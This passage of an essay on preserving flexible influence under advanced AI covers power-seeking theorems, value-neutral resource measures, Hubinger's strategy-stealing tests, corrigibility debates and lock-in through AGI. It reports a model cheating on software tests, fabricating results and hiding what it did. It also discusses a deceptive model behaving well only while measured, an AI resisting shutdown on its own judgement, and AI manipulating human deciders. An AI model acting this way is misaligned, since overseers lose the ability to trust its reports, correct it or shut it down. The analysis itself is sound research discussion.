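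He then argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't close the gap. In their model, an AI can continue in the ordinary world or enter a single shutdown state. Suppose we replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of rooms where the AI can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that for most reward functions entering it is at least as good as continuing in the ordinary world, even if all the AI can do there is count sheep. If we accept that an AI would go there, we have an easy way to make it harmless. We might instead answer that a clever AI would notice that the rooms are much alike, but then the number of states matters little, and the fact that shutdown is a single state can't show that an AI would avoid it.

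Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us anything about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could harm her in many other ways, so most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime, but that doesn't mean it is only luck that he isn't a criminal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related complaint, that convergence arguments tend to imagine an agent with one overriding goal.

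The best answer I know of predates the 2026 paper.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to an earlier version of the argument, which appeared as *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he doesn't try to show that AI will be dangerous.

Tarsney describes a position by the *prospects* it offers, meaning the probabilities of different outcomes that an agent there could bring about. Suppose position A widens the range of prospects available in position B in every direction. From A, an agent can get its favorite prospect from B, or improve on it by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So A is strictly better for every agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that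 money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's prospects in this way, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

Neither of Thorstad's objections to counting applies to this result, because it holds for each goal separately, without counting states or rearranging values. It doesn't cover the bank robbery, because Tarsney grants that an agent may dislike certain actions in themselves, and then no intermediate goal is certain to attract it. But a deferring coalition needs only Goal Realization, because it wants to know whether resources would help with whatever it decides, and Thorstad accepts that money helps with many goals. Whether the coalition would take the actions needed to get those resources is the sixth question on the checklist.

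Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and here Tarsney proves a negative result. Without further information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions can reliably predict which of two positions it is likelier to choose. With four possible outcomes, his example works like this:

- In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
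- In the *steering* position, the agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth always gets a good outcome with the veto, but only five times in six by steering. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it one time in three with the veto and half the time by steering. So the coalition should gather vetoes if it may conclude that most futures are fine as long as the worst don't happen, and the means to bring about particular futures if it may conclude that only a few are any good.

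Tarsney adds that the ranking problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. A coalition with nearly all of every resource would be in much the same position. The problem is worst when there are many competitors and none comes close to that much power.

### Which measures suit which values

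| Measure | Neutral among | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Values served by things that will still be for sale | Very large holders; things nobody sells; values that want less wealth to exist |
| Primary goods | People who want to form and revise their own plans in a free society | Values that need one particular kind of society; people who need more resources to do the same things |
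| Number of options, or empowerment | Values on which every distinguishable option or state counts equally | Almost all actual values |
| POWER | Groups that agree on how likely each goal is and how to compare their scales | Groups that disagree on either |
| Wider prospects in every direction | All expected-utility maximizers that care only about outcomes and aren't indifferent between them | Choices that involve a trade-off |

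No measure in the table is neutral across all values, but the coalition can make the choice of measure matter less by changing what it holds. In the opening example, it could swap 30 units of land for 30 of computing power and hold 50 of each. It would then have 50% of the points whether it ended up caring about nature, digital minds or any mixture of the two. Holding the same fraction of every resource gives the same share under any values that score resources by a weighted sum. The coalition gives up the chance of having 65%, but it avoids the risk of learning after a century of reflection that it has only 35%.

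The coalition has to adjust its holdings over time to keep them balanced. If the world's computing power doubles every few years and its land doesn't, the coalition has to acquire half of all new computers to maintain its half share, and may have to sell land to do it. Some sources of influence can't be divided, such as the chair of a committee or the trust of a particular community. To decide whether to pursue those, the coalition has to guess which values it is likely to end up with.

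## Delegating the gathering and protecting the people who will decide

Even a coalition that knows what to gather will have to leave much of the gathering to AI systems and institutions, which may serve some goals far better than others. The coalition also has to protect certain living people, because its goal is whatever they would decide after long thought. A rival that already knows its goal can write it down, keep spare copies and check its progress.

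### Goals that are easy to check

Developers train a machine-learning system by scoring what it does and adjusting it until the scores improve. If the goal is trading profit, they can score it every day. But when a system is meant to keep a coalition's options open, nobody knows the true score until the coalition tries to use its influence, perhaps fifty years later. Until then, the developers have to train on a stand-in, such as the value of the assets or the approval of the people who read the system's reports.

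A stand-in for a goal is useful only up to a point. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how people optimize a useful metric so far that optimizing it further does no good, or does harm. Suppose a coalition scores its AI on how much of the portfolio it could sell within a month. The AI gets a perfect score by buying bonds that trade every day in calm markets but that no one will buy in a panic, when the coalition most needs to sell.

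In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", and thought this could lead to a slow catastrophe. Institutions have a similar weakness, which he listed separately among the eleven failures. A ministry charged with preserving the freedom of future governments has no equivalent of waiting lists or exam results by which to measure its work, so its staff will drift toward tasks with measurable results.

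The loss can be large even if every AI is loyal. Say a coalition and a rival each hold half of all influence. The rival wants something easy to count, and its AI doubles the rival's resources. The coalition's AI has a vaguer goal and adds only 20% to the coalition's. The coalition's share of influence falls to 37.5%, so its retained share is 75%. After a second such round, its retained share is 53%, just below the 56% it needs in the opening section's main example.

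### Hubinger's test

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), Hubinger proposed checking the AI itself for this weakness. He imagined splitting a model into an objective and a procedure for optimizing any objective it is given. The procedure is *value-neutral* if giving it to people with many different goals doesn't change how resources are distributed among them.

To measure this, take each goal U in some set and work out how much the procedure improves matters by U's own standard, compared with doing nothing. Then see how much those gains differ:

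non-neutrality = standard deviation, over all goals U, of [V(U, with the procedure) − V(U, doing nothing)]

V is the expected future value according to U, in units comparable across goals. If three goals gain 10 each, the result is 0. If they gain 18, 10 and 2, the average gain is still 10, but the result is about 6.5.

Hubinger argued that some of the strategies an AI needs to stay competitive may be hard to justify to a human overseer. If the AI could show that a strategy was value-neutral, he suggested, the overseer could allow it without following every step.

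Commenters pointed out that optimization can increase the number of paperclips but not perpetual motion machines, so even a fair procedure would produce very unequal gains. They also said that a deceptive model might behave neutrally only while being measured. Hubinger answered that the measure applies to the model's internal algorithm, not its output, but he granted that a model that plans ahead could still evade it. Another commenter asked why people couldn't tell the AI to limit its pursuit of the goals it understands until it understands the rest. A coalition with no competitors could do that, but one with a rival would fall behind by holding back.

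In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), Hubinger replaced the raw gain with a kind of percentile, building on a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It works like this:

1. Start with a probability distribution over everything a system might do, with more weight on simple policies.
2. Imagine a *quantilizer*, a device that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of that distribution, as judged by goal U.
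3. Find the *q* at which the quantilizer does as well as the AI.
4. The AI's *optimization power* for U is −log₂ *q*. If the AI matches a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of policies, it has 10 bits.

An AI, or a method of training one, is compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimization power varies little across the goals people might want it to pursue. Measuring this power by the percentile at which the AI's policy ranks among possible policies makes hard and easy goals comparable. This doesn't help with a goal that nothing can advance, because all policies do equally well.

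His example was an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at the first task, Pichai may give it a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out. He may have to do so if Google's competitors are using similar systems.

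In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out a flaw. A program that pursues a goal usually has to contain a description of that goal. Complicated goals have longer descriptions, and the distribution in step 1 gives longer programs lower probability. So a system that is equally competent at everything can seem to apply more optimization power to complicated goals. Suppose the general machinery takes 100 bits to write down, one goal takes 10 and another takes 500. The system scores roughly 110 bits on the first goal and 600 on the second. Kosoy proposed correcting for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agreed. In this example, that means subtracting the length, which leaves roughly 100 bits for each goal.

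The definition is clear, but nobody can run it as a test yet, because no computer can calculate that distribution exactly. It also covers only the goals in the chosen set. Hubinger's set contains the values *we* might want an AI to pursue, and a system could serve all of those equally well while serving a paperclip maximizer better. He expected most early advanced AIs to be near copies of one another, in which case a coalition could learn a good deal about its competitors' AIs by testing its own. It should still add its rivals' goals to the set, along with "gather influence for people who will decide later".

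### Deferring to people who make mistakes

An AI that serves every goal equally well can still lead to bad outcomes if its users choose poor goals. Christiano wanted AI systems to be *corrigible*, a word he used broadly in *Corrigibility* for a system that helps its users correct their mistakes, stay informed, and "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". Max Harms goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He would give an AI no values at all and have it defer entirely to its operators, accept any modification and not care if they switched it off. Such an AI sounds ideal for a coalition with no settled values.

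In the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing post, Wei Dai objected that such an AI inherits its user's strategic mistakes. The user may not see that a reputation, a strategic location or a technology with a long lead time will prove valuable. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You can see that your opponent is getting better positions, but this doesn't help unless you hand every move to a program that simply tries to win.

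Christiano replied that he was imagining instructions closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it", or simply "get me flexible influence", than to "start a car company". The AI should satisfy the user's *preferences on reflection* about near-term things such as control, knowledge and resources, meaning roughly what the user would prefer after thinking the matter through. So the user doesn't have to know which resources are valuable. The AI would learn that from an even more capable AI, whose judgement reflects everything unaligned systems know about the subject.

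Dai then asked what happens when the user and the user-on-reflection disagree. An AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and so resist being switched off. Christiano answered that satisfying someone's preferences on reflection isn't the same as being corrigible, and that people may want to enforce corrigibility anyway as a precaution. Dai added that the AI would also have to learn how its user would want to reflect, and that nobody had shown this to be easy. Christiano agreed that the AI must be trying to do the right thing, and said he expected people to fail mainly by not achieving this. Stuart Armstrong (2018) raised a similar worry in *The limits of corrigibility*, arguing that the more powerful and long-term an AI's decisions are, the more it must understand human values even to defer properly.

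Christiano's reply probably answers the chess objection, but it does so by letting the AI predict conclusions that the coalition meant to reach for itself. That seems acceptable for choosing means. The AI could use its forecasts to decide whether to buy ports or patents, while the members themselves keep present-day control over shutting it down and over any irreversible spending. The coalition will then lose some of its share whenever the members stop a plan they would later have approved.

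### Where alignment stood in 2026

All this assumes the AI is trying to do what its users want. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so the post probably doesn't overstate the cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted answers it wasn't supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done.

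METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11.3 hours. The Decoder puts the other end of the range at over 270 hours, and METR considered none of the figures reliable. OpenAI's own system card, quoted by R&D World, also mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

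These failures on coding tests don't prove that the model has hostile aims. But METR was in a good position to catch them, since it had access to the model's reasoning and its tasks had rules that a model could break. A coalition that asks an AI to keep its options open can't state such precise rules, and it may not find out for decades that the AI passed its checks without doing what the coalition intended.

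### The deciders have to survive

Suppose an aligned AI gathers half the world's resources for a coalition, and then everyone in the coalition dies. The AI can act on its best guess about what they would have wanted, but they can no longer do the reflection that was supposed to improve on that guess. A rival AI needs only its hardware and a copy of its goal, so a plague favours it. Christiano lists this problem as *human fragility*. Dai noted that some humans want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and might build AI for that purpose. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

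The larger the coalition, the smaller the fraction of its influence it loses by spending on protection. Suppose it spends 1% of its assets every year on shelters, vaccines and guards, while a rival spends nothing and both otherwise grow at the same rate. If the coalition starts with half of all influence, it keeps 71% of that share after 60 years and falls to the 56% threshold after about 95. If it starts with 99% of all influence, it still keeps 99% of that share after 60 years, because almost everyone is spending at the same rate.

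### The deciders can be talked round

A rival that can change what the deciders want doesn't have to kill them. If the rival is a machine with a fixed goal, the coalition can't retaliate by changing that goal. The coalition's own AI may also change what the deciders want, even without a rival's help, because manipulating people into approving of its actions can be easier than acting in ways that deserve their approval.

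In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Half the conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

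| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
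| AI | Instructed to provide information | About 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years got about 7 pence more per person, and the AI got about 21 pence more.

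Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants couldn't tell which claims were wrong, and they were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the claims were inaccurate.

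But the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy, so the results may not apply to carefully chosen deciders thinking about what matters most. The researchers also tested separate conversations, whereas a rival could talk to the deciders every day for decades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains the effect or compounds it.

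Manipulation lowers *q*, the chance that reflection leads to the right values. In the main example *q* is 0.9, and deciding today has a 0.5 chance of being right. If there is a 20% risk that a rival captures the deciders, and captured deciders always choose wrongly, *q* falls to 0.72, and the coalition must keep 69% of its starting share for waiting to match deciding today. At a risk of about 44%, waiting is no better than deciding today even if the coalition keeps its whole share.

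### What protection costs

A coalition could protect its deciders from both germs and arguments by moving them to a remote place and letting nothing in. But moral reflection depends on new facts and on people who disagree, so isolation also reduces *q*. If it cuts *q* from 0.9 to 0.7, it is worth doing only when the risk of capture would otherwise exceed 22%. Many people would also refuse to live this way because they want to see their friends.

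Allowing outside contact under rules seems less burdensome than banning it, and the persuasion study suggests some rules. The coalition could make outside AI systems write briefly and slowly, have someone check factual claims before the deciders read them, and wait a year before acting on any change of mind. None of these is enough alone. The slowed AI in the study still moved people by roughly ten points, as much as the best human persuaders did, and a patient rival can keep talking throughout the waiting period. Whoever checks the claims also gains power over the deciders. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about the companies that build persuasive AI, which can choose which positions their models will argue for. If the coalition's own AI does the checking, its alignment matters even more.

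A coalition could also keep a reserve group apart, with a record of the coalition's original views, to take over or cast a veto if the main group seems compromised. The reserve would have to judge whether the others have been manipulated or have merely learned something, which is hard to do from outside. More speculatively, a coalition might want to suspend people and revive them in a safer time. Nobody can yet do this with a living adult, and suspended people can't reflect, so suspension would protect them without bringing a decision closer.

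### Drift over generations

If reflection takes longer than a lifetime, the founders' successors will finish it. Suppose that at each handover the coalition loses a tenth of its remaining influence to people who would use it in ways the founders would reject even after careful thought. It would keep 59% of its original influence after five handovers and 53% after six. Human rivals lose influence in the same way, so the coalition would lose ground mainly to competitors whose goals don't change, such as an AI.

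Some changes in values are good. A coalition of slave owners, for example, should hope that its members' grandchildren disagree with it. Change is harmful when it comes from something other than learning or argument, such as forgetting, fashion or (as a later section discusses) ideas that spread because they attract followers easily. People living through a change may be unable to tell which kind it is.

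Christiano's 2013 essay gives a reason to worry less, since machines with stable goals could stop the drift. Such a machine could preserve the founders' arguments and evidence, explain them to each new generation and flag changes that nobody can give a reason for, without having to contain the founders' values. The coalition would still have to decide how much the machine may resist change, because blocking every change the founders would have disliked would lock in the values they wanted to examine, and blocking none would leave the machine only recording the drift.

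## Influence that only early, committed actors can win

A coalition can buy land or shares without saying what it will use them for, but it can't write a constitution without making commitments, because every clause settles a question that it may have wanted to leave open. The same is true of technical standards, moral codes, political movements and the written values that companies give their AI models. A committed rival can build its answers into these early, and the coalition can't do the same without choosing answers of its own.

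### Rules that take sides

Suppose 100 delegates meet to write a constitution, which they can adopt by a simple majority. Forty belong to the coalition, which hasn't decided whether digital minds could have rights. A rival with 30 delegates wants a clause saying that digital minds can never have rights, and gets it passed by trading votes with 21 others. Later amendments need a two-thirds majority. If the coalition concludes fifty years later that digital minds matter a great deal, it will need 67 votes to remove a clause that passed with 51.

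The coalition could have voted against the clause, but it couldn't have copied it. The equivalent move would have been to entrench the opposite answer, which the coalition had no reason to prefer.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* discusses a parliament with obscure rules. Christiano tentatively suggested copying the choice of rules by keeping the option to set up a different parliament that favours no particular values.

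The coalition faces at least two difficulties. Enough people have to follow it out before the old parliament controls the courts and the army. It also has to design a parliament that favours no values, which is hard because somebody has to decide who votes. Giving every copy of an AI a vote gives power to whoever can afford the most copies, while giving none of them a vote excludes AIs from the decision.

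The other cases work in much the same way:

- An engineering committee can't publish a standard for plugs that leaves their shape open, and a code of medical ethics has to either allow doctors to help patients die or forbid it.
- A movement attracts people by telling them what it is for.
- A company that trains a model to follow a written statement of values has to put some values in the statement. If it leaves a question out, the training data will probably supply an answer.

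### Why the first few choices matter so much

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple model of early advantage. In *History Matters*, Hand shows how to run it on a spreadsheet. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each new ball can represent a person who copies the choice of a randomly chosen predecessor.

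The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After three reds in a row, the urn holds four red balls and one blue. Red's share fluctuates at first and then settles. Before the first draw, every final share is equally likely. After three reds, red's expected final share is 80%, and its chance of ending above half is 15 in 16.

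In an urn that already holds 51 balls of each colour, three reds in a row raise red's expected final share from 50% to only 51.4%. Red's supporters would have to add 153 red balls to raise it to 80%, compared with three in the new urn.

In this model, an undecided coalition can still protect itself by backing both sides. If it adds 50 balls of each colour to the new urn, red's final share will be between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so the coalition can choose either colour later.

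That protection fails if people favour whatever is ahead out of proportion to its share. In Hand's second version, a colour that makes up two thirds of the urn has an 84% chance of being drawn next, and the urn soon fills with one colour. An even split is possible, but it is unstable because the slightest lead tends to grow.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how individual choices could produce this kind of tipping. In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people use it. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who prefer the other choose it, and its lead can only grow.

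Suppose that once A or B leads by ten users, everyone who arrives afterward chooses the leader. Until then, each new user is equally likely to choose either. From an even start, A wins half the time. If A's supporters bring four committed users at the beginning, A wins 70% of the time, and with eight it wins 90% of the time. If B is already twenty ahead, four more users of A change nothing, because B still leads by sixteen. A coalition that sends two users to each side at the beginning doesn't change the odds either.

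Arthur found that it is hard to keep two competing technologies in use by subsidizing the one that has fallen behind, because a small subsidy won't help it recover and a large one will shift the market to it. But he also noted that both can last if the gains from having more users eventually run out.

An early advantage may come from someone who was trying to do something else. Hand's example is nuclear power. The first reactor to generate electricity used gas and graphite, but engineers knew more about light-water reactors because the US Navy had studied them for submarines. Light-water reactors eventually made up about 70% of the total. Hand simulated this head start by giving light water four balls at the start and the two other designs one each. In ten runs of 30 draws, light water came first nine times, and its share ranged from 28% to 81% across all ten. Hand chose the size of the head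 start arbitrarily, so the simulation shows only that a modest one could have been enough.

Politics may be even more prone to path dependence than markets. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, points out that formal institutions resist change and that winners can use public authority to increase their advantage. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, warns against explaining every such case by growing popularity. He puts more weight on limited money, space or time, which make one choice rule out another. If Page is right, the coalition should worry most about positions that only one party can hold, such as control over a country's constitution, even if nobody seems to be competing for them yet.

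### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of an early choice that stuck is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at the layout in 1873 because it made his machine's typing bars jam less often. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (Paul David, 1985) describes how employers then bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned on the machines that employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so other manufacturers adopted QWERTY. Hardly anybody switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, although David cited US Navy tests suggesting that the gain in speed would pay for retraining within ten days.

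Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy tests badly documented and the comparison between groups unfair, and noted that Dvorak himself had served as a Navy officer and an expert on such studies. In a 1956 government test by Earle Strong, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout took more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY typists did better. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced plenty of competition from other keyboards, including in public typing contests.

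They make the stronger case about speed, and their reasoning should reassure a coalition about technical standards. If a new layout were much better, someone could make money by paying for the switch, so a bad standard should survive only when switching would cost more than it gained. Moral standards lack this protection. If a law treats animals as property, nobody profits from replacing it with a better one, and the animals can't pay for the change.

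### How large does a committed minority have to be?

People also change conventions without being paid to, when enough others insist on something different. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked both people to name it. They earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. They saw their partner's answer but not the rest of the group's.

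Each group settled on a name. Then people working for the researchers, who made up between about 15% and 35% of a group, began to insist on a different one. The new name took over in the five groups where they made up at least about 25%, but not in the five where they made up less. The researchers' model had predicted a threshold of 25% for people who remember about as many past rounds as the participants seemed to, and it predicts a higher one for people with longer memories.

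Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar game with AI models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, usually in populations of 24 copies and sometimes as many as 200. The copies chose letters as names, scored points for matching and remembered only their last few rounds. They formed conventions without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn them. The minority needed ranged from about 2% of the population to about 67%, depending on the model and on which convention the minority was attacking.

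So 25% isn't a general law of social change. The names meant nothing to the participants, and people give up a name much more easily than a religion. Participants couldn't leave, argue or punish dissenters. The researchers supplied the committed minority, whereas a real movement has to find people who won't give in, which may be the harder part. Nobody in the experiments was committed to defending the old convention.

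Still, the way the minority won should worry a coalition that puts off deciding its values. The people who switched were those who went along with whatever their recent partners had said. If the coalition's members treat every convention as provisional, they may be among the first to switch.

Taylor's teams, described in the section on guarantees, don't help much either. If the coalition made up 75% of a group, it could split into three committed teams, each as large as a rival with the other 25% and each insisting on its own randomly chosen name. One of the coalition's names would probably win, but the coalition would have won a convention it had never judged to be good, and it couldn't use that victory to get anything else.

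### Ideas that recruit more easily

Ashery and colleagues also found that when individual copies of a model had no preference between two names, a population of them could still settle on one particular name far more than half the time. This bears on movements because something about how a convention spreads can favour it, even if nobody prefers it at first.

Christiano calls the human version *asymmetric persuasion*. In his example, it is easier to persuade people of a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, than of subtler values. People with the simple ideology can then use persuasion as a strategy that people with subtler values can't copy.

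A doctrine spreads well if new members can repeat it in a sentence, act on it this week and see who the opponents are, and even better if it requires them to recruit others. "Gather resources and decide later" has none of these advantages. Its supporters can't promise newcomers that the group is right, and the reward comes after a period of reflection that newcomers may not live to see completed.

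Small differences in recruitment compound. Suppose the coalition and a rival movement start at the same size, and the coalition grows by 5% a year while the rival grows by 10%. After 15 years the rival is twice as large, and the coalition's share of the two has fallen from 50% to 33%. After about 20 years the coalition has kept less than 56% of its original share, the minimum it needs in the opening section's main example. It will lose less if it has sources of influence besides members.

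Christiano thought this problem more important than the manipulation of a few deciders, because it arises before anyone has powerful AI. He was less sure how bad it is. He endorsed some kinds of argument and deliberation, and a coalition shouldn't want back people who changed their minds for good reasons. But he wouldn't trust a change of mind produced by a computer that had searched every possible argument for one that works. A coalition can judge its own losses the same way, by asking whether the people who left heard the best case for staying.

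### Early choices that last

A committed rival's early win matters less if the effects fade after a few generations. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that some may not fade. It describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely once it has artificial general intelligence, or AGI:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
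2. Give it the means to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rulers who could design their successors or live indefinitely would have more ways to preserve their values.

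A group doesn't need any of this technology at the beginning. If leaders can secure their position for ten years, they may use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. So the last good moment to object may come well before anyone can make a rule permanent. He thinks the American founders could turn out to be an example, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its constitutional values into what follows.

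The argument is stronger on what will be possible than on what will happen. It requires that people solve alignment well enough to give a machine a lasting goal and that no outside power upsets the arrangement. MacAskill cites cases from history to support his claim that leaders will try to entrench their values, but one of them shows how such attempts can fail. Mary I burned Protestants to keep England Catholic, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. MacAskill can answer that Mary couldn't live forever or choose her successor's beliefs, and that future rulers might do both.

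He expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. As a crude illustration, suppose committed actors capture a third of all long-run influence through early, value-laden moves. If the coalition gets none of that third but keeps its proportional share of the rest, its retained share is 67%, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile in the main example. Waiting stops being worthwhile if committed actors capture more than 44%.

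Actors can win some early prizes before settling their values. According to the essay, whoever first claims distant star systems might hold them indefinitely, because they may be easy to defend. But a star system can serve almost any purpose, so a coalition that hasn't decided on its values can claim one as easily as anyone else, if it is willing to race for it.

### The values written into AI models

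A coalition that wants AI systems to defer to their users can ask only for deference to be built into a model, while other groups can ask for much more. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written constitution. Whoever shapes such a document can influence the advice that millions of people get without owning any of the resources those people use. This influence may outlast the model, because developers use current models to help train the next ones.

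The documents that set out AI models' values are still easy to change. Anthropic published a constitution in 2023 and a very different one in January 2026. So for now, a say in how the company revises the document is more valuable than a paragraph in it, and closer to the flexible influence a coalition wants. If developers ever hand the job of revising it to the models, or governments write one version into law, the advantage will shift to whoever got their paragraph in first.

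The 2026 constitution also shows that a statement of values can leave room for reflection, since it directs Claude to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, wants advanced AI to have "good, reflective values" and to accept correction. A coalition could ask for reflective values without knowing where the reflection will lead. But asking for them is still a commitment, and people who think their scripture has already answered moral questions will oppose it.

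### Committing early, keeping the rules open and buying in later

A coalition should commit early to the few things it is confident about, and to things it could easily undo. Suppose that effort spent on an early clause gains three times as much influence as the same effort saved for later, and that the coalition would keep everything it saved. If reflection would give it a 90% chance of being right later, and a wrong clause is merely worthless, it should commit whenever it is more than 30% sure of the clause. But an entrenched mistake can be worse than worthless, because the coalition may have to fight it later. If a wrong early clause does as much harm as a right one does good, the coalition should be more than 65% sure before committing.

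MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. A clause can expire unless legislators renew it. For example, the First Bank of the United States had a twenty-year charter, which Congress let lapse in 1811. But West Germany's 1949 Basic Law, meant to last only until a reunited people could adopt a constitution, stayed in force after Germany reunited in 1990.

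An expiry date does little to limit a commitment's effects when each adoption encourages the next. In Arthur's model, a group that backs technology A until A leads by ten users can then withdraw its support without changing the outcome. Allies will also offer less in return for a promise that expires, and the coalition has to win the argument again at each renewal, perhaps against a rival that has grown.

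**Defending open rules.** MacAskill thinks that committing today to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He would aim instead for *viatopia*, a condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. It probably includes a low risk of extinction, many moral views that can flourish, and thoughtful procedures for large decisions. The coalition can commit to this goal now. Its members can defend free speech and the right to leave, and refuse to vote for unamendable clauses, as stubbornly as any rival defends its doctrine.

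This is probably the best of the three remedies, but it has drawbacks. Open debate also gives a platform to ideas that spread easily, so the coalition may protect the movement that overtakes it. Open rules benefit everyone who is undecided, including people who do nothing to defend them. The coalition may also be tempted to entrench openness, as Germany's Basic Law does by forbidding amendments to some of its principles, including human dignity and democracy. That protects against a future majority that wants a dictatorship, but it would also stop one that had found something better than democracy.

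The urn example suggests how much more a coalition would need if it acted late. Three balls added at the beginning had the same effect as 153 added later, a ratio of 51 to 1, and the ratio would have been higher if the urn had been running longer. Arthur's model gives no gradual way back into a market that has tipped, so the coalition would have to save enough for one large push. It can buy some positions, such as a controlling stake in a company that owns a standard, but others aren't for sale because the people who hold them believe in what they are defending.

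The coalition will do better if it waits for a new contest in which early moves still matter. A new technology, the collapse of a government or the founding of an international body can make old advantages worth much less, and a coalition with money and trained people ready can be early next time. It will still need to know which rules to support when that happens. These openings may also become rarer. According to Forethought's essay, disruption from new technology should stop once a civilization has discovered nearly everything there is to discover, and a single dominant power could remove the pressure of competition between states.

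## Rivals willing to waste, gamble or threaten

Taylor's guarantee applies to shares of a fixed total. A rival that can shrink or destroy the total, and minds the loss less than the coalition does, can use this advantage against the coalition. It can do so without acting early or breaking any moral rule.

### The button game

Wei Dai invented a small game that isolates this advantage. A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. A wants to win but would be fairly content if B won, while B cares only about winning.

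| | A wins | B wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

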